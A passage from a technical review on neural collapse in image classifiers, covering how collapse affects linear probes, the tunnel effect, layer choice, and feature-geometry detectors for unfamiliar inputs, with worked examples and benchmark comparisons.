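| 0.1 | 97.7% | 92.1% |
| 0.01 | 97.7% | 57.9% |
| 0.001 | 97.7% | 50.8% |

Rounding has a similar effect. The 16-bit format bfloat16, common in AI hardware, represents numbers between 1 and 2 in steps of 1/128, or about 0.008. If one coordinate of a class mean is 1.5, a shift of 0.001 in either direction disappears when the hardware rounds the result. With 32-bit numbers, the steps are about 0.0000001, so the shift remains.

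Xu and Liu (2023), in *Quantifying the Variability Collapse of Neural Networks*, give a general reason why scale alone doesn't matter to an ideal probe. For any invertible matrix V, replacing every feature vector h with Vh and the probe's weights W with WV⁻¹ leaves all the scores unchanged, so the lowest loss a probe can reach is also unchanged. Xu and Liu state this for a loss that can include a penalty on the probe's weights, but it holds in general only without the penalty, because multiplying by V⁻¹ can change the size of the weights.

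A penalty on a probe's weights can hide a small signal almost completely. In the example above, suppose the two classes are at +1 and −1 along one direction, and a matches the sign of the class in 60% of cases. A least-squares probe without a penalty relies mostly on v and is about 98% accurate, but it needs a weight of about 79 along v. With a penalty of 0.01 times the squared length of the weights, that weight alone would add about 63 to the loss, while a probe that always outputs zero has an error of only 1. The best penalized probe therefore follows the class, and its accuracy falls to 60%.

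Rescaling the features so that every direction has the same variance removes this problem, but it also amplifies directions that contain only noise, which can make a probe overfit when there are few examples. Stopping training early acts much like a penalty, because gradient descent learns a weight at a speed proportional to the variance of its input. At ε = 0.01, learning the weight along v takes about 10,000 times as many steps as at ε = 1.

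### Why small differences remain

Without a penalty on the features, a network can minimize its loss while the features within each class still vary in directions that don't affect the head's scores. Xu and Liu observed this in a ResNet50 trained on ImageNet. During training, the variation within classes fell steadily along the directions that separate the class means but kept growing in all other directions combined. The standard NC1 metric leaves out those other directions, so it can fall even as the variation available to a probe grows.

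*Neural Collapse by Design* points to another way a network can avoid collapse. If weight decay applies to the head but nothing limits the features, the network can shrink the head and lengthen the features by the same factor. This lowers the penalty without changing the scores, so training can drive the loss towards zero without reaching exact collapse.

### Recovering classes that the labels merged

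These leftover differences can contain detailed information about the input. In *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?*, Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023) merged CIFAR-10's ten classes into five arbitrary pairs, such as airplane with dog and cat with ship. They trained a ResNet-18 on the five merged labels until NC1 was low and the five class means formed a simplex. Within each merged class, the features still formed two clusters that matched the original classes.

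To test how much information the clusters held, they proceeded in four steps:

1. They reduced the training features of each merged class to two dimensions with t-SNE, a method that keeps neighbouring points together but distorts distances.
2. They split each merged class into two clusters.
3. They trained a linear probe on the original features to predict the resulting ten cluster labels.
4. They matched clusters to the original classes and measured the probe's accuracy on CIFAR-10 test images.

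The probe was more than 93% accurate, about the same as an ordinary ResNet-18 trained on all ten labels. Guessing the original class from the merged label alone would be 50% accurate, because each merged label covers two equally common classes. The clusters were still visible after 1,000 epochs of training.

Clustering magnified the small gaps, but the final probe was linear and used the original features. The procedure did require knowing that each merged class had two parts. Because the test images were new to the network, their features had probably collapsed less than the training features, which may have made the probe's task easier.

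The order of events during training also suggests that the inputs shape the features before the labels do. Examples of the same original class moved closer together first, and the paired classes did so later. Yang and colleagues found related behaviour when they split each class at random into two labels. The features first approached ten clusters instead of twenty, and traces of the ten original classes remained at the end.

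Similar classes are harder to recover. When the training labels were the 20 official groups of CIFAR-100, each containing five related classes, the features of bicycles and motorcycles mixed together but stayed apart from those of buses and trains. The features of crabs and lobsters also mixed. Classes within a group separated much better when the groups were random. A probe may therefore miss subtle differences that the labels ignore, even if it recovers large ones.

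The effect also depends on the architecture and training settings. It appeared in ResNet and DenseNet but not in VGG, and it was stronger at some learning rates and weight decay strengths. Yang and colleagues proved that clusters with the same label stay separate in a small network with one hidden layer, but only for widely separated Gaussian clusters in a very high-dimensional input space. So a collapsed network can retain other information, but it may not always do so.

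### Experiments in which collapse accompanies loss

Hui and colleagues found that networks whose training features had collapsed more reached lower test accuracy after fine-tuning on a related task. They trained a ResNet-18 to separate animals from objects, using eight CIFAR-10 classes, and saved it at several stages of training. They then fine-tuned each saved network to tell all eight classes apart, using 10,000 images it had not trained on. They found the same pattern when they trained a fully connected network to separate odd from even digits and fine-tuned it to recognize all ten digits.

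This evidence bears only indirectly on probes, because fine-tuning changes every layer. Hui and colleagues left out their results for linear probes, saying that probes performed much worse than fine-tuning. The saved networks also differed in how long they had trained, so collapse may not have caused the decline. Still, the result is compatible with what Yang and colleagues found, because animals and objects are natural groups, and members of the same group are more alike than an airplane and a dog.

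### The tunnel effect

Probing each layer in turn gives more direct evidence of information loss. *The Tunnel Effect* (Masarczyk, Ostaszewski et al., 2023) divides a trained image classifier into two parts. The early layers, called the extractor, make the classes linearly separable. The remaining layers, called the tunnel, compress the activations but barely improve accuracy on the trained classes. The tunnel starts at the first layer where a probe for those classes reaches 95% of the network's final accuracy.

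In a VGG-19 trained on CIFAR-10, the tunnel began at layer 7 of 19. In a ResNet-34, it began at layer 20 of 34 for CIFAR-10 and layer 29 for CIFAR-100.

The researchers then trained probes for ten CIFAR-100 classes on the activations of networks trained only on CIFAR-10. Probe accuracy rose through the extractor and fell in the tunnel. In most experiments, probes were most accurate at the last layer before the tunnel. The researchers also reversed the task, training networks on different numbers of CIFAR-100 classes and probing them for CIFAR-10. Networks trained on fewer classes had longer tunnels, and their probes lost accuracy at an earlier layer.

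Another experiment isolates the effect of the tunnel layers. Masarczyk and colleagues trained a VGG-19 on five CIFAR-10 classes and then on the other five. They kept the extractor from the second round and trained new probes to classify the first five classes. A probe on the extractor's output was 74.4% accurate. When they passed that output through the tunnel from the first round, a probe on the tunnel's output was only 56.1% accurate.

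The tunnel resembles neural collapse but forms much earlier in training. Masarczyk and colleagues measured the numerical rank of each layer, which is roughly the number of directions in which its features vary substantially. In the deeper layers, the rank fell to near the number of classes within the first 75 training steps, long before the terminal phase.

A low numerical rank is weaker evidence of lost information than a fall in probe accuracy. The rank measure ignores any direction whose variance is less than a thousandth of the largest. In the worked example, the variance along v falls below that threshold, yet an ideal probe can read the property with 97.7% accuracy.

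### What makes the tunnel stronger or weaker

In *What Variables Affect Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Pretrained Models?*, Harun, Lee and colleagues (2024) tested whether the tunnel effect extends beyond small images and few classes. They trained 64 networks under varied conditions and fitted 8,604 linear probes to their layers. Their main metric is the accuracy of the final layer's probe divided by the accuracy of the best layer's probe, measured on a dataset the network was not trained on. A value of 100% means there is no tunnel. A value of 50% means that if the best layer's probe scores 60%, the final layer's probe scores 30%.

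The table shows averages for matched pairs of conditions. Cliff's delta measures the effect size, from 0 when the two groups overlap completely to 1 when they don't overlap at all.

| Comparison | Accuracy retained | Effect size |
|---|---|---|
| Without augmentation / with it | 64.3% / 78.4% | 0.37 |
| VGG with 17 layers / with 11 | 69.4% / 89.2% | 0.54 |
| VGG that shrinks small images early / later | 64.9% / 84.4% | 0.53 |
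| ResNet-18 with large first filters / VGG with small ones | 66.7% / 76.7% | 0.31 |
| ResNet-34 / VGG with 11 layers and fewer parameters | 62.8% / 87.2% | 0.68 |

The last two comparisons change the whole architecture, so they can't isolate the effect of filter size or number of parameters. The depth and augmentation results are less confounded. Augmentation also suppresses NC1, which fits the idea that more spread within classes leaves more for a probe to read.

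In an analysis of all the variables together, the number of training classes had the largest effect on the accuracy retained. Harun and colleagues checked this by keeping the training set at 10,000 images and dividing it among 10, 50 or 100 classes. More classes greatly weakened the tunnel, while adding images to a fixed set of classes made little difference. Higher image resolution also helped, but had only a small effect on this metric.

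The tunnel was strong in 39 of the 64 networks and negligible in four. The researchers also examined eight widely used networks that others had trained on all 1,000 ImageNet classes. Most had no tunnel, and the two ResNet-50s had a weak one. Harun and colleagues therefore revised the hypothesis, proposing that the tunnel starts later as the training data becomes more diverse and disappears when the data is diverse enough.

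They also failed to reproduce the harm the tunnel did in the two-round experiment. In a ResNet-18 trained on 50 ImageNet classes and then 50 others, retraining recovered 57.2% accuracy on the first 50 with the tunnel in place and 52.5% without it.

### How collapse can help with few examples

*On the Role of Neural Collapse in Transfer Learning* makes the opposing case, that collapse helps a network learn new classes from a handful of examples. Write V for the paper's pairwise measure of collapse, the average variance within two classes divided by the squared distance between their means. The argument has three steps:

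1. If V is small on the training images of the original classes, it should also be small on new images of those classes, given enough images per class.
2. If the original classes are a large random sample from some wider population of classes, V should also be small for new classes from that population, provided that the network keeps their means apart.
3. If V is small for the new classes, a few examples are enough to estimate each class mean, and the nearest mean usually gives the right class.

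For k classes with n examples each, the paper bounds the error of the nearest-mean rule by 16(k−1)V(1 + 1/n). With five classes, five examples each and V = 0.001, the error is at most 7.7%. At V = 0.02, the bound exceeds 100%, so it places no limit on the error.

In the experiments, networks were trained on 5 to 60 classes, and a linear classifier was then fitted to five examples of each of five new classes. Accuracy on the new classes was higher for networks trained on more classes. In one comparison on small ImageNet photographs, it reached 72%, where guessing would give 20%.

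However, the networks that did best on new classes were less collapsed on their own training data. As the number of original classes grew, V rose on those classes and fell on the new ones. These experiments therefore don't show that stronger collapse on the original classes helps. Later training could also hurt. With the same learning-rate schedule, choosing a network from the first 60 epochs instead of the last ten of 100 raised five-example accuracy by 1.6 to 2.7 points on three datasets.

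A probe can also work without small V. *Directional Neural Collapse Explains Few-Shot Transfer in Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) measures only the variance along the line between two class means, because only that variance can change which mean is nearer. Self-supervised networks, which train without class labels, can have little variance along these lines and a lot in other directions.

For example, suppose two class means are one unit apart and each class has a variance of 0.01 in each of 100 directions. The total variance within each class is 1, so V = 1 and the classes look uncollapsed. But the standard deviation along the line between the means is only 0.1, so the boundary halfway between them is five standard deviations from each mean. If the means are known, a linear rule makes almost no errors, and a probe could still use the other 99 directions to read other properties.

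### Collapse on which classes?

The studies' results conflict less once we separate collapse on the network's original classes from collapse on the classes a probe has to distinguish in a new task. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) measured both in *Understanding and Improving Transfer Learning of Deep Models via Neural Collapse*. When they grouped features by the new task's classes, lower NC1 (stronger collapse) went with higher probe accuracy, both across several families of image networks and across the layers of a single ResNet-34 and a single vision transformer.

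The relationship between NC1 and accuracy follows partly from the definition of NC1, since low NC1 for the new classes means they form tight, separate clusters. It was also imperfect. In one set of experiments, NC1 measured on CIFAR-10 predicted accuracy on other datasets better than NC1 measured on those datasets.

When Li and colleagues measured NC1 on the original training classes, the relationship reversed, and less collapse went with better transfer up to a point. In one experiment the trend ended near an NC1 of 1, and in another it continued beyond 2. The trend can't continue indefinitely, because an untrained network has a high NC1 but doesn't separate classes well.

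Some disagreement about whether collapse harms transfer may come from how collapse is measured. Xu and Liu propose a variability collapse index, 1 − Tr(Σ_T†Σ_B)/rank(Σ_B), which is zero at full collapse and does not change under invertible linear transformations. In two groups of experiments, they trained ResNet50s on ImageNet with different settings and probed them on ten other datasets. In both groups, models with less collapse on this index transferred better relative to their ImageNet accuracy. With three older metrics, the relationship reversed between the two groups.

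The number of original classes explains much of the remaining conflict. If every new input landed exactly on one of C class means, the features could distinguish at most C kinds of input. Two classes would provide at most one bit of information, 60 classes about 5.9 bits and 1,000 classes about 10. Telling ten equally common new classes apart takes 3.3 bits, more than two original classes could provide. Real features contain more information than this, but a probe must rely far more on small leftover differences after strong collapse on two broad classes than after collapse on a thousand varied ones.

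### Choosing a layer

No single layer is best for every probe. *Intermediate Layer Classifiers for OOD generalization* (2025) compared probes on different layers when the test data differed from the training data. The layer just before the final features did better than the final features on every dataset. The best layer varied, though, and on two face datasets still earlier layers also did better than the final one.

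*Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* (2026) finds the same pattern in large pretrained transformers. The further the new data were from the pretraining data, the earlier the best layer to probe was. The paper offers neural collapse and the tunnel effect as possible explanations, but notes that most of the evidence for them comes from smaller networks trained for one task.

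A sensible procedure is to train probes at several depths and compare them on held-out data that resemble the inputs expected in use. When many layers are compared, the best score is likely to be partly luck, so the final accuracy should be measured on a separate test set. The best layer for a probe may also be a poor one for detecting unfamiliar inputs, because detection can benefit from tighter clusters.

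Li and colleagues suggest choosing the layer with the lowest NC1 for the property of interest, which avoids training a probe at every layer. This is useful for a first selection, but the standard metric can be unstable because it inverts the eigenvalues of Σ_B, and inverting a very small one can inflate the result. In the ResNet50 that Xu and Liu studied, the smallest of the 999 meaningful eigenvalues was about 0.002. Xu and Liu's index instead divides by the total covariance, whose eigenvalues are larger.

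Low NC1 on training data can also reflect overfitting when the network itself was trained on those data. When Li and colleagues fine-tuned a ResNet50 on photographs of pets, NC1 fell from 1.49 to 0.12, but test accuracy was 86.3%, compared with 90.9% for a linear probe on the original network.

### Control tasks

A control task repeats the probing experiment with the information of interest removed. To test whether features contain more than the trained label, an experimenter can shuffle the property's values among examples of the same class and train a second probe. Shuffling preserves the link between the property and the label but breaks the link between the property and the individual input, so on held-out data the second probe can beat the label-only baseline only by chance. In the chemicals example, a real probe with 87% accuracy would beat its control by only about two points.

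Shuffling within the network's predicted classes is better than shuffling within the true classes, because a misclassified input may have features near the wrong class mean. Even then, a probe might read only the network's confidence, so monitors for language models also need a control for confidence.

The balance of the probe's training data can matter more than whether the features have collapsed. Hill and colleagues studied networks that relied on misleading cues, such as a water background when identifying waterbirds. Retraining only the last layer on held-out data, which amounts to fitting a new linear probe, had improved accuracy on unusual cases such as waterbirds on land. The researchers first suspected that this worked because the held-out features had not collapsed.

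Their experiments did not support this. They found no clear collapse within the usual number of epochs, either in ResNet-50s fine-tuned on photographs of birds and celebrities or in their BERT models. Retraining helped when the held-out data had a better balance of common and unusual cases than the original training data, but not when the balance was the same.

For a property with two values, the simplest safeguard is to make both values equally common within each class, which lowers the label-only baseline to 50%. Repeating the test with a stronger penalty, lower numerical precision or a little added noise shows how much the result depends on very small differences between features.

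## How do detectors use this geometry to spot unfamiliar inputs?

A post-hoc detector scores inputs using the features or class scores of a trained classifier, without changing its weights. Neural collapse suggests several ways to compute this score, because a normal input's features should lie near one class mean, within the few directions that the class means span, and at a typical distance from the centre. An unfamiliar input can fail one of these conditions and meet the others, so detectors that check different conditions often disagree. All the evidence below comes from image classifiers.

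### Class scores and energy

The simplest detector uses the highest softmax probability, where softmax converts the class scores s_c into probabilities that sum to one. Energy, which Weitang Liu and colleagues proposed in 2020, uses the scores directly:

E(x) = −T log Σ_c exp(s_c/T).

T is a temperature, often set to 1. The largest score dominates the sum, so at T = 1 the negative energy lies between the highest score and the highest score plus log C. Low energy indicates a normal input.

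Energy keeps information that softmax discards. The scores (10, 2, 2) and (8, 0, 0) give identical probabilities, but their energies are about −10 and −8. In a fully collapsed network, two inputs can't differ in this way, because the weight vectors sum to zero and so the scores always have the same total.

Collapse also lets an energy-based detector use one threshold for every class. If each weight vector is α times its class mean and all class means have length R, a training example's score for its own class is αR², up to a shared bias, so the typical energy is the same for every class.

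Energy depends on the features only through the head, so any part of a feature vector that is perpendicular to all the weight vectors has no effect on it. Energy also falls as features get longer in a direction aligned with one of the weight vectors, so an unfamiliar input with unusually long features can get a score that marks it as very normal.

### Distances to the class means

The Mahalanobis detector, which Kimin Lee and colleagues introduced in 2018, measures distance in units of the normal spread. Its designer computes the mean μ_c of each class and the shared within-class covariance Σ_W from the training features. For a new input with features h, the squared distance to class c is

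d_c(h) = (h − μ_c)ᵀ Σ_W⁻¹ (h − μ_c),

and the score is −min_c d_c(h). A deviation counts for more in a direction where normal features vary little. This is the right measure if each class is a Gaussian cloud and all the clouds have the same shape.

Müller and Hein found in 2025 that dividing every feature vector by its length before these steps improves the results, probably because it makes the clouds closer to Gaussian. They call this version Mahalanobis++.

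Kim and Yoon (2026), in *MahaVar*, add a term for the distances to the other classes. A normal input is close to one class mean and far from all the others, so its distances vary a lot. An unfamiliar input tends to be fairly far from every class mean, so its distances vary less. The score, again on features of length one, is

−min_c d_c(h) + α Var_c[d_c(h)],

where Var_c is the variance across classes and α sets the weight of the second term.

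Kim and Yoon derive this from NC2 and a weak form of NC1, in which every normal input lies within a distance ε of its class mean and ε is less than half the distance K between any two class means. As ε shrinks, the variance of the squared Euclidean distances approaches (C−1)K⁴/C². They also prove that this variance is higher for normal inputs than for any unfamiliar input whose direction is far enough from every class mean. The theorem doesn't cover unfamiliar inputs that point towards a class mean.

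### Directions and lengths

Ben Ammar, Belkhir and colleagues (2024), in *NECO*, use the fact that collapsed class means span only C−1 directions. Their detector works in three steps:

1. Apply principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions of greatest variance, to the training features, and keep the first d directions.
2. Project a new feature vector h onto them. Call the result Ph.
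3. Compute NECO(x) = ‖Ph‖/‖h‖.

The score is a ratio that equals 1 if the features lie entirely within the main directions and 0 if they lie entirely outside them. For vision transformers, Ben Ammar and colleagues multiply it by the highest class score because they found that the ratio alone needed calibration.

Collapse describes only the training data, so the method needs an assumption about unfamiliar inputs. Ben Ammar and colleagues propose a fifth property, NC5, which says that as training continues, the average feature vector of a set of out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs becomes perpendicular to every class mean. They trained a ResNet-18 for 350 epochs and a vision transformer for 6,000 steps on CIFAR-10, and tested both with CIFAR-100 and SVHN as OOD data. The average cosine between the OOD mean and the class means fell to low values in both networks.

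"NECO: NEural Collapse Based Out-of-distribution detection" proves that NC1, NC2 and NC5 together give the OOD mean a NECO score of zero. This result concerns the average of the OOD inputs, but a detector has to score each input separately. Suppose a three-class network maps a third of the OOD inputs to each class mean, plus the same small component perpendicular to the plane containing the means. The average of their features is perpendicular to every class mean, as NC5 requires, but each input gets a NECO score close to 1.

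The variance term in MahaVar is closely related to NECO. Write u = h − μ_G, and suppose the class means m_c form a perfect simplex with length R. The squared distance from u to m_c is ‖u‖² + R² − 2⟨u, m_c⟩, and only the last term differs between classes. The dot products ⟨u, m_c⟩ average zero, and their squares sum to R²‖Pu‖²C/(C−1), where P projects onto the span of the class means. The variance of the squared distances is therefore

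4R²‖Pu‖²/(C−1).

If u has length one, its NECO score is ‖Pu‖, so the variance is proportional to the square of that score. The match is only approximate in practice, because MahaVar uses Mahalanobis distances and does not subtract the global mean.

Liu and Qin (2023), in *Detecting Out-of-distribution through the Lens of Neural Collapse*, compare features with the head's weight vectors instead. Under NC1 and NC3, h − μ_G approaches a positive multiple of w_c for training examples of class c. Their detector, NCI, measures this alignment for the predicted class and adds a term for length:

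NCI(x) = ⟨w_c, h − μ_G⟩/‖h − μ_G‖ + α‖h‖₁.

The first term is the cosine between the two vectors multiplied by the length of w_c. Liu and Qin avoid measuring the distance to w_c because that would require estimating the multiple, which is imprecise in a network that has not fully collapsed. In the second term, ‖h‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the features. They include it because normal features must spread out to form a simplex, whereas nothing in training pushes unfamiliar features away from the origin.

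NCI needs only the global mean and one weight vector per input, so it takes about as long to run as the softmax detector. But it relies on NC3, which some optimizers, including AdamW, can fail to produce.

BootOOD, a related method, relies more directly on the length, or norm, of features. It creates artificial unfamiliar features by altering those of normal inputs, and trains a small extra head on them so that unfamiliar inputs have smaller norms than normal ones. Because of this extra training, it is not purely post-hoc.

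### Three inputs, several verdicts

A small example shows where the scores disagree. It has three features and three classes. The class means lie in a horizontal plane at 120° to one another, each one unit from the origin, with the first at (1, 0, 0). The global mean is at the origin, each weight vector is five times its class mean, and there are no biases. Normal features vary around their class mean with a standard deviation of 0.1 in every direction.

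Now consider three inputs, all of which the network assigns to class 1:

- a normal input at (0.9, 0.1, 0.1)
- an off-plane input at (1, 0, 1)
- a central input at (0.1, 0, 0)

Higher means more normal for every score in the table except Mahalanobis distance, where lower means more normal. The last column assumes that each threshold accepts 95% of normal inputs. The example computes NCI with ordinary length instead of ‖h‖₁ so that the result doesn't depend on how the axes are drawn.

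| Score | Normal | Off-plane | Central | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative energy | 4.50 | 5.00 | 1.17 | central |
| Squared Mahalanobis distance | 3 | 100 | 81 | both |
| NECO | 0.994 | 0.707 | 1.000 | off-plane |
| NECO × highest class score | 4.47 | 3.54 | 0.50 | both |
| NCI, α = 0.01 | 4.95 | 3.55 | 5.00 | off-plane |
| NCI, α = 1 | 5.85 | 4.95 | 5.10 | both |

Energy accepts the off-plane input, and even scores it as more normal than the normal input, because the vertical direction doesn't affect the head's output. NECO misses the central input instead, because that input lies exactly in the plane and the ratio doesn't measure its length. NCI with a small α also misses the central input, which points straight along a weight vector. Raising α fixes this. Real networks have hundreds of features, so ‖h‖₁ is much larger than in this example and a smaller α is enough.

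A detector using Mahalanobis distance rejects both unfamiliar inputs here, but only because normal features vary so little vertically. If their vertical standard deviation were 0.5, the off-plane input would have a squared distance of 4, well within the normal range. This can matter in practice because Xu and Liu found that variation outside the directions separating the classes kept growing as a ResNet50 trained on ImageNet.

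Dividing features by their length makes detectors miss the central input again. The vector (0.1, 0, 0) becomes (1, 0, 0), which is the mean of class 1, so Mahalanobis++ and MahaVar would both accept it. The problem may be milder in networks with non-negative features, where the global mean is not at the origin. A feature vector near the global mean then still points between the classes after the division.

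### Results on standard benchmarks

Kim and Yoon compared most of these detectors under OpenOOD v1.5, a standard test protocol. They used a ResNet-18 for each CIFAR dataset and averaged the ImageNet results over a ResNet-50 and two vision transformers, Swin-B and ViT-B. The table gives AUROC, then FPR95, both in percent. AUROC is the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen normal input as more normal than a randomly chosen OOD input, so guessing gives 50%.

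| Detector | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest softmax probability | 89.9 / 51.3 | 78.7 / 79.9 | 80.8 / 66.4 |
| Energy | 90.1 / 39.8 | 80.3 / 78.3 | 73.6 / 70.2 |
| Mahalanobis | 88.1 / 66.5 | 66.9 / 90.7 | 80.2 / 62.9 |
| Mahalanobis++ | 90.8 / 49.6 | 82.8 / 70.3 | 87.8 / 47.4 |
| NCI with length term | 90.4 / 49.9 | 81.4 / 77.8 | 85.2 / 57.4 |
| MahaVar | 91.1 / 45.6 | 83.8 / 68.0 | 88.6 / 44.7 |

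MahaVar had the best averages on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet among the 17 detectors tested. On CIFAR-10, the energy detector had the lowest FPR95, and a detector based on nearest training examples had the highest AUROC. Methods that prune or rescale activations did better than MahaVar on the ResNet-50 but failed badly on the two transformers.

Detection performance also varies with the unfamiliar images, which averages don't show. With MahaVar on ImageNet, FPR95 was 16% for photographs of plants from iNaturalist but 76% for SSB-Hard, a set of classes chosen to resemble those in ImageNet.

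Most of the improvement over the original Mahalanobis detector comes from dividing features by their length, which lowered the average FPR95 on ImageNet by 15 points. Adding the variance term lowered it by another 2.7 points, though variance alone reached an AUROC of only 59.9%. Adding the term raised AUROC by about 1.2 points in ResNet-50 and Swin-B, but by only 0.3 in ViT-B. Kim and Yoon attribute the smaller gain to ViT-B's 768 features, which are too few for a simplex of 1,000 classes.

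They chose α for ImageNet using a validation portion of OpenImage-O, which also supplies one of the five OOD test sets. They therefore tuned the detector with unfamiliar images that a real user may not have. Liu and Qin instead chose α for NCI using images of random noise.

Liu and Qin report that NCI performed best overall against thirteen other detectors across CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, though not best on each dataset. They also show that NCI does not require full collapse. By epoch 50 of training a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, it reached an AUROC of 94.4% with SVHN as OOD data, compared with 91.3% for softmax probability. Ben Ammar and colleagues report that NECO outperformed earlier detectors with a ResNet-18 on both CIFAR datasets and with vision transformers on ImageNet.

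### Which detector suits which network?

Each study finds its own detector ahead on average, so a comparison by researchers who aren't promoting a detector is useful. In *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025) tested 22 detectors on 280 VGG-13 networks trained from scratch and 40 vision transformers fine-tuned from pretrained weights. The training data was CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, CIFAR-100 with its classes merged into 20 groups, or TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes. The VGG-13s were trained with ordinary cross-entropy or one of two methods that teach a network to signal uncertainty or abstain.

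They used four distance measures and a clustering algorithm to sort the OOD datasets into near, mid and far groups. The distances were from the training data, measured in CLIP, a separate model that represents images and text in a shared space. For CIFAR-10, the near group contains CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, the mid group two scene datasets and the house numbers of SVHN, and the far group textures and another scene dataset.

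Their main metric is AUGRC, which is roughly the rate at which a system accepts failures, averaged over all possible thresholds, so lower is better. For each condition, they used rank tests to find the detectors that were statistically indistinguishable from the best one.

| Task | VGG-13 | Fine-tuned vision transformers |
|---|---|---|
| Spotting errors on normal inputs | softmax-based scores | softmax-based scores |
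| Near OOD | energy, highest class score | no single family |
| Mid OOD | CTM, fDBD, energy | kernel PCA reconstruction error |
| Far OOD | CTM, fDBD, NNGuide | residual, ViM, pNML |

CTM scores an input by the largest cosine between its features and any weight vector. fDBD averages the distances from the features to the boundaries between the predicted class and each other class, then divides by the features' distance from the global mean. NNGuide multiplies the energy score by the input's similarity to nearby training examples.

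The detectors that perform best on transformers mostly measure the part of an input's features that lies outside the main directions of the training features. The residual score is the length of that part, and ViM combines it with the energy score. Kernel PCA is a nonlinear version of the same idea. pNML estimates how much the prediction would change if the head were updated on the new input.

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier suggest that energy does relatively worse on VGG-13 as the shift grows because very unfamiliar images can have unusually long features, which inflate every score that depends on length. CTM and fDBD largely avoid this problem. The explanation seems to conflict with Liu and Qin's observation that unfamiliar features tend to be short. Both can be true of different datasets, in which case no rule based on feature length would work for all of them.

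The two kinds of network also differed in how far they had collapsed. The cosine between the head and the class-mean matrix, averaged for each dataset, was 0.94 to 0.98 in the VGG-13s but only 0.37 to 0.57 in the transformers. As one would expect from such poor alignment, scores based on the weight vectors did less well on the transformers.

The researchers also tried removing minor directions from the features before scoring. In the VGG-13s, keeping only the main directions of the whole training set improved Mahalanobis distance in 50 of 64 comparisons. In the transformers, using the main directions of the predicted class gave the largest gains.

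### Choosing a detector from collapse metrics

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier tested whether collapse is related to detector performance. For every pair of networks, they measured how much the two differed on eight metrics of NC1 to NC3 and how much their detector rankings differed. The correlation between these differences was 0.63, 0.62 and 0.37 for the three VGG-13 training methods and 0.70 for the transformers. Networks with similar geometry therefore tended to suit similar detectors.

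Part of this relationship reflects other differences between the networks. When the researchers controlled for performance on normal data, the correlations were between 0.32 and 0.59. When they also controlled for training dataset and learning rate, the correlation for the transformers fell to 0.09 and was no longer significant.

They then built a predictor that uses only the eight metrics to recommend detectors, with a separate logistic regression for each detector. They fitted it to the VGG-13s and applied it unchanged to 56 ResNet-18s. Without OOD data for the new networks or information about the kind of shift, it recommended about eight of the 22 detectors for each network.

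They scored each shortlist by its regret, which is the AUGRC of its best detector minus the AUGRC of the best of all 22 detectors. The table shows AUGRC multiplied by 1,000.

| Shift | Predicted shortlist | Always CTM | Random shortlist of the same size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near | 0.93 | 2.08 | 1.46 |
| Mid | 0.88 | 3.56 | 1.38 |
| Far | 0.50 | 2.57 | 1.43 |

The predictor's regret was 55% to 80% lower than that of CTM, the strongest single detector. But this comparison favours the predictor, because it lists eight detectors and so has more chances to include a good one. Compared with random lists of the same size, its regret was 36% lower for near and mid shifts and 65% lower for far ones. To achieve this regret, the user would also have to pick the best detector from the list, which would normally require OOD data.

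Surprisingly, one of the predictor's coefficients favours NCI when the weight vectors are close to a simplex but the class means are less well aligned with them, even though Liu and Qin derived NCI from that alignment. The predictor estimates whether a detector is competitive with the others, and CTM gains most when alignment is strong, so the coefficient does not mean that NCI works better without NC3.

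The predictor did much worse on other kinds of network. On the fine-tuned transformers, its average regret was 3.01, worse than the 2.08 of random shortlists. On 47 ImageNet models, its average regret was 1.05 against 1.25, which was not a significant difference. On linear classifiers trained on the features of two pretrained image encoders, it failed on far shifts, with a regret of 8.08 compared with 0.85 for always using Mahalanobis++. The evidence supports choosing detectors this way only across closely related convolutional networks.

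Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier did not test language models, object detection or training data with classes of unequal size, and they did not measure how much computation the detectors need. They measured the degree of collapse that each training method produced but did not control it, so their correlations can't show whether changing it would change which detectors work.

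## Does stronger collapse make unfamiliar inputs easier or harder to detect?

Stronger collapse can make unfamiliar inputs easier or harder to detect. It pulls normal inputs closer to their class means, which leaves more empty space, and an unfamiliar input that lands there is easier to detect. But the same training can erase whatever made that input different. Experiments on image classifiers show both effects, and the usual collapse metrics can't distinguish them because they measure only normal inputs.

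### Spread and shift

Take one direction in feature space along which normal inputs have a standard deviation of σ. Unfamiliar inputs have the same spread, but their average is shifted by δ. A detector that accepts 95% of normal inputs sets its threshold 1.645σ above their average. It then also accepts a share Φ(1.645 − δ/σ) of the unfamiliar inputs, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Suppose further training cuts σ from 1 to 0.1:

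| What happens to the shift | σ | δ | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before further training | 1 | 1 | 74% |
| It stays the same | 0.1 | 1 | below 0.1% |
| It shrinks along with the spread | 0.1 | 0.1 | 74% |
| It shrinks faster than the spread | 0.1 | 0.01 | 94% |

The last three networks could all have the same NC1, which depends on σ but not on δ. Collapse helps detection only if the shift shrinks less than the spread does.

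### Collapsing one part of a network

In *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning*, Harun, Gallardo and Kanan (2025) make the most direct case that stronger collapse improves the detection of unfamiliar inputs. They argue that it also makes new classes harder to learn from the same activations, so they use a different layer for each task.

They split the network into an encoder, a projector and a classifier head. The encoder contains all the usual layers before the head, and an entropy penalty keeps its output spread out. The entropy of a Gaussian with standard deviation σ is log σ plus a constant, so it falls without limit as σ approaches zero. Penalizing low entropy therefore discourages full collapse. In practice, Harun and colleagues scale the encoder's outputs to length one and add this term to the loss, with a weight of 0.05:

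L_reg = −(1/N) Σ_n log min_{i≠n} ‖z̄_n − z̄_i‖,

where z̄_n is the scaled output for example n in a batch of N. The term grows when an example lies very close to its nearest neighbour.

The projector has two layers whose weights form simplex ETFs and stay frozen during training. It scales its output to unit length (L2 normalization) and passes the result to a trainable head.

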